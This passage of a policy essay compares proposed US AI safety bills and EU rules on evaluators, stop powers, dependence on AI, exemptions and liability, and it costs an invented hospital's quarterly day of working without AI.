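| Proposal | Who would check | When the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
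| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | If it seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Whenever it lacked approval for release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | If it posed an imminent catastrophic risk (earlier version) |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators, whom the developers may pay | If it posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage |

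The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes the earlier version of the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's draft is the most specific about what counts as danger. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. It would also have to threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or involve large enough financial damage.

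A similar test for chemicals would have been little use against lead or asbestos. By 1925, eleven workers had died making the lead additive, well short of 50, and the far greater harm to children was neither imminent nor provable. Asbestos has killed far more than 50 people, but they die decades after breathing the fibres. Dependence on AI would fail the test on both timing and cause. The test is a reasonable limit on an emergency power, since a government that could halt any product over a slow and disputed harm might abuse that power, but it means that slow harms need a separate law.

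Outside evaluators would mostly monitor how companies build AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI itself, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides up its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. None of these figures measures what happens to the people who use AI.

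If asked, auditors with access to usage records could learn something about dependence by counting how many customers use a model every working day and how often students ask for an answer instead of a hint. Outages would be especially useful. If a service failed for three hours, auditors might be able to tell from the records whether customers caught up with the work afterwards or lost it. The records would not show whether an accountant could still do the tax forms by hand, or whether customers used a competitor's model during the outage.

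Measuring dependence on AI requires testing people in schools and workplaces. International monitoring of CFCs is a useful precedent, because scientists detected illegal CFC-11 in the atmosphere while official figures put production at zero. The equivalent for AI would be to regularly test a random sample of students, doctors and other workers without AI, with the tests run by someone who doesn't sell it. These tests would be worth starting soon, because the baseline will resemble a world without AI less with each year of delay.

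How evaluators are paid also matters. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results. That is stricter than the lead industry's arrangement for paying Robert Kehoe, but an evaluator who hopes to be rehired may still be lenient. The SAFE AI Act avoids this problem by using government staff.

### Exemptions, payments and lawsuits

The Montreal Protocol exempted a use of CFCs as essential only if it was necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no acceptable alternative. No major AI proposal has a comparable exemption, and because none limits ordinary use, an exemption would have little to cover. The closest provisions are exceptions to particular bans, such as the medical and safety exception to the EU's ban on inferring workers' emotions.

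If a government limited ordinary use of AI, copying the exemption rule for CFCs could backfire. Makers of asthma inhalers were exempt from the CFC ban but lost the exemption as substitutes appeared. A hospital that had stopped training doctors to work without AI could truthfully say it had no alternative, so the most dependent users would have the best claim to an exemption, and their claim would get stronger every year. A better rule would exempt the hospital only if it trained a set number of people to do the work without AI.

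Payment for those who lose by the change is also missing. The closest measure is workforce development in the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. Training can help workers adapt to AI, but it does not pay anyone to keep an alternative going. Constantin reports that OpenAI says pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that its answer is for all developers to accept the same rules.

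A fund modelled on the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund would pay the extra cost of keeping the ability to work without AI. It might cover a hospital's slower training sessions, or the salary of a teacher whose course few students would pay for. Governments would struggle to calculate the extra cost, because employers could claim money for training they would have provided anyway. The Multilateral Fund faced the same problem, and its members still agreed on what to pay for.

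American asbestos use fell partly because injured workers could sue. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would help a company whose computers were attacked by an AI agent, but not workers who lost a skill by using AI as its maker intended. Those workers would also have to prove what they had lost, and the firefighters who challenged the asbestos rule could not persuade judges that an increased risk of cancer was an injury.

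### Exit plans and human oversight

European law addresses dependence more directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm that buys an outside computing service for a critical or important function must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business. It must have a documented and tested plan for moving the work to another supplier or bringing it in-house. This rule can cover an AI model that a bank rents to check payments for fraud.

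The rule reduces dependence on a supplier, which is valuable when a company can withdraw a model within months. But a bank can satisfy it by replacing Claude with GPT-6, much as the Pentagon could replace Claude with a competitor, without employing anyone who can spot a suspicious payment unaided. Financial firms must also test their business continuity plans at least once a year. With a small change to this duty, a regulator could ask them to include a day on which no AI works.

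The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. They must also be aware that people tend to trust machines too much. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

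People who can stop an AI system may not be able to do its work. A radiologist who overrides an AI on one scan can still use it on the next, and the Act does not require a hospital to have enough radiologists to read every scan without it. Oversight could also become a formality if the overseers lose the skill to recognise mistakes.

Chemical plants have a better model for this. In 2022 an AI system controlled part of a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days, with separate safety equipment ready to shut it down if the pressure or temperature became dangerous. Such equipment keeps a plant safe but does not keep it running, so some safety specialists propose that plants prove they can operate for 72 hours without AI. Operators would have written conditions for switching the AI off, the authority to do so without asking a manager, and a target such as bringing the plant under stable manual control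 within 30 minutes. After a failure, the AI would at first only give advice, while people ran the plant and compared their decisions with its suggestions. None of the laws and bills described here requires such a test.

### A hospital's day without AI

Suppose a hospital with a yearly budget of €300 million uses AI to draft medical notes, check scans and mark growths during colonoscopies. It decides to work without AI for one weekday every three months. (The hospital and its costs are invented.)

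Before the first test, staff have to find all the AI the hospital uses, including any built into other equipment. Newer MRI scanners, for example, may use AI to construct the image itself, and scans can take longer without it. The search could be worthwhile even if the hospital then postponed the test, because it has to know which AI tools it has before it can plan to replace them.

On the day, the hospital would record how long each department took to start working by hand, how many patients it treated and which tasks nobody on duty could do. It would also need to know what the doctors missed, and the safest way to find out is to leave the AI running where they cannot see it. During each colonoscopy, a colleague watches the AI's screen and speaks up if the doctor misses a growth. Radiologists read each scan without the AI, which then checks it before the report goes out. Patients keep most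 of the benefit of AI, though doctors who know someone will catch their mistakes may be less careful than they would be in a real failure.

Most of the cost is staff time:

| | Extra hours | Hourly cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 staff writing notes by hand, 45 minutes each | 300 | €80 | €24,000 |
| 300 scans, 2 minutes longer each | 10 | €100 | €1,000 |
| 20 planners and observers, 8 hours each | 160 | €60 | €9,600 |
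| One test day | 470 | | €34,600 |

Four such days would cost €138,400 a year, less than 0.05% of the budget. Finding the staff time would be harder. If the 400 staff could not work longer on a test day, the 300 hours spent on notes would mean postponing about 900 twenty-minute appointments. The hospital could avoid many of these postponements by testing one department at a time, but then it would not learn what happens when all of them slow down together.

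A single test day would reveal large failures, such as a department that could not work at all, but it would be nearly useless for detecting gradual deskilling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop the size of the one in the Polish study (from 28.4% to 22.4%) at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 820 examinations before the drop and 820 after. A hospital that does 20 colonoscopies a day would need 41 test days for each group, which would take about ten years at four test days a year.

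If 41 hospitals each ran one test day using the same method, they would have the first 820 examinations at once, and could repeat the test a few years later. In practice they would need somewhat more than 820, because results from the same doctor tend to be alike. A health ministry could organise this, but a single hospital could not. The ministry would also have to stop hospitals from putting their most experienced doctors on duty for the test, because a hospital could otherwise pass every year until those doctors retired.
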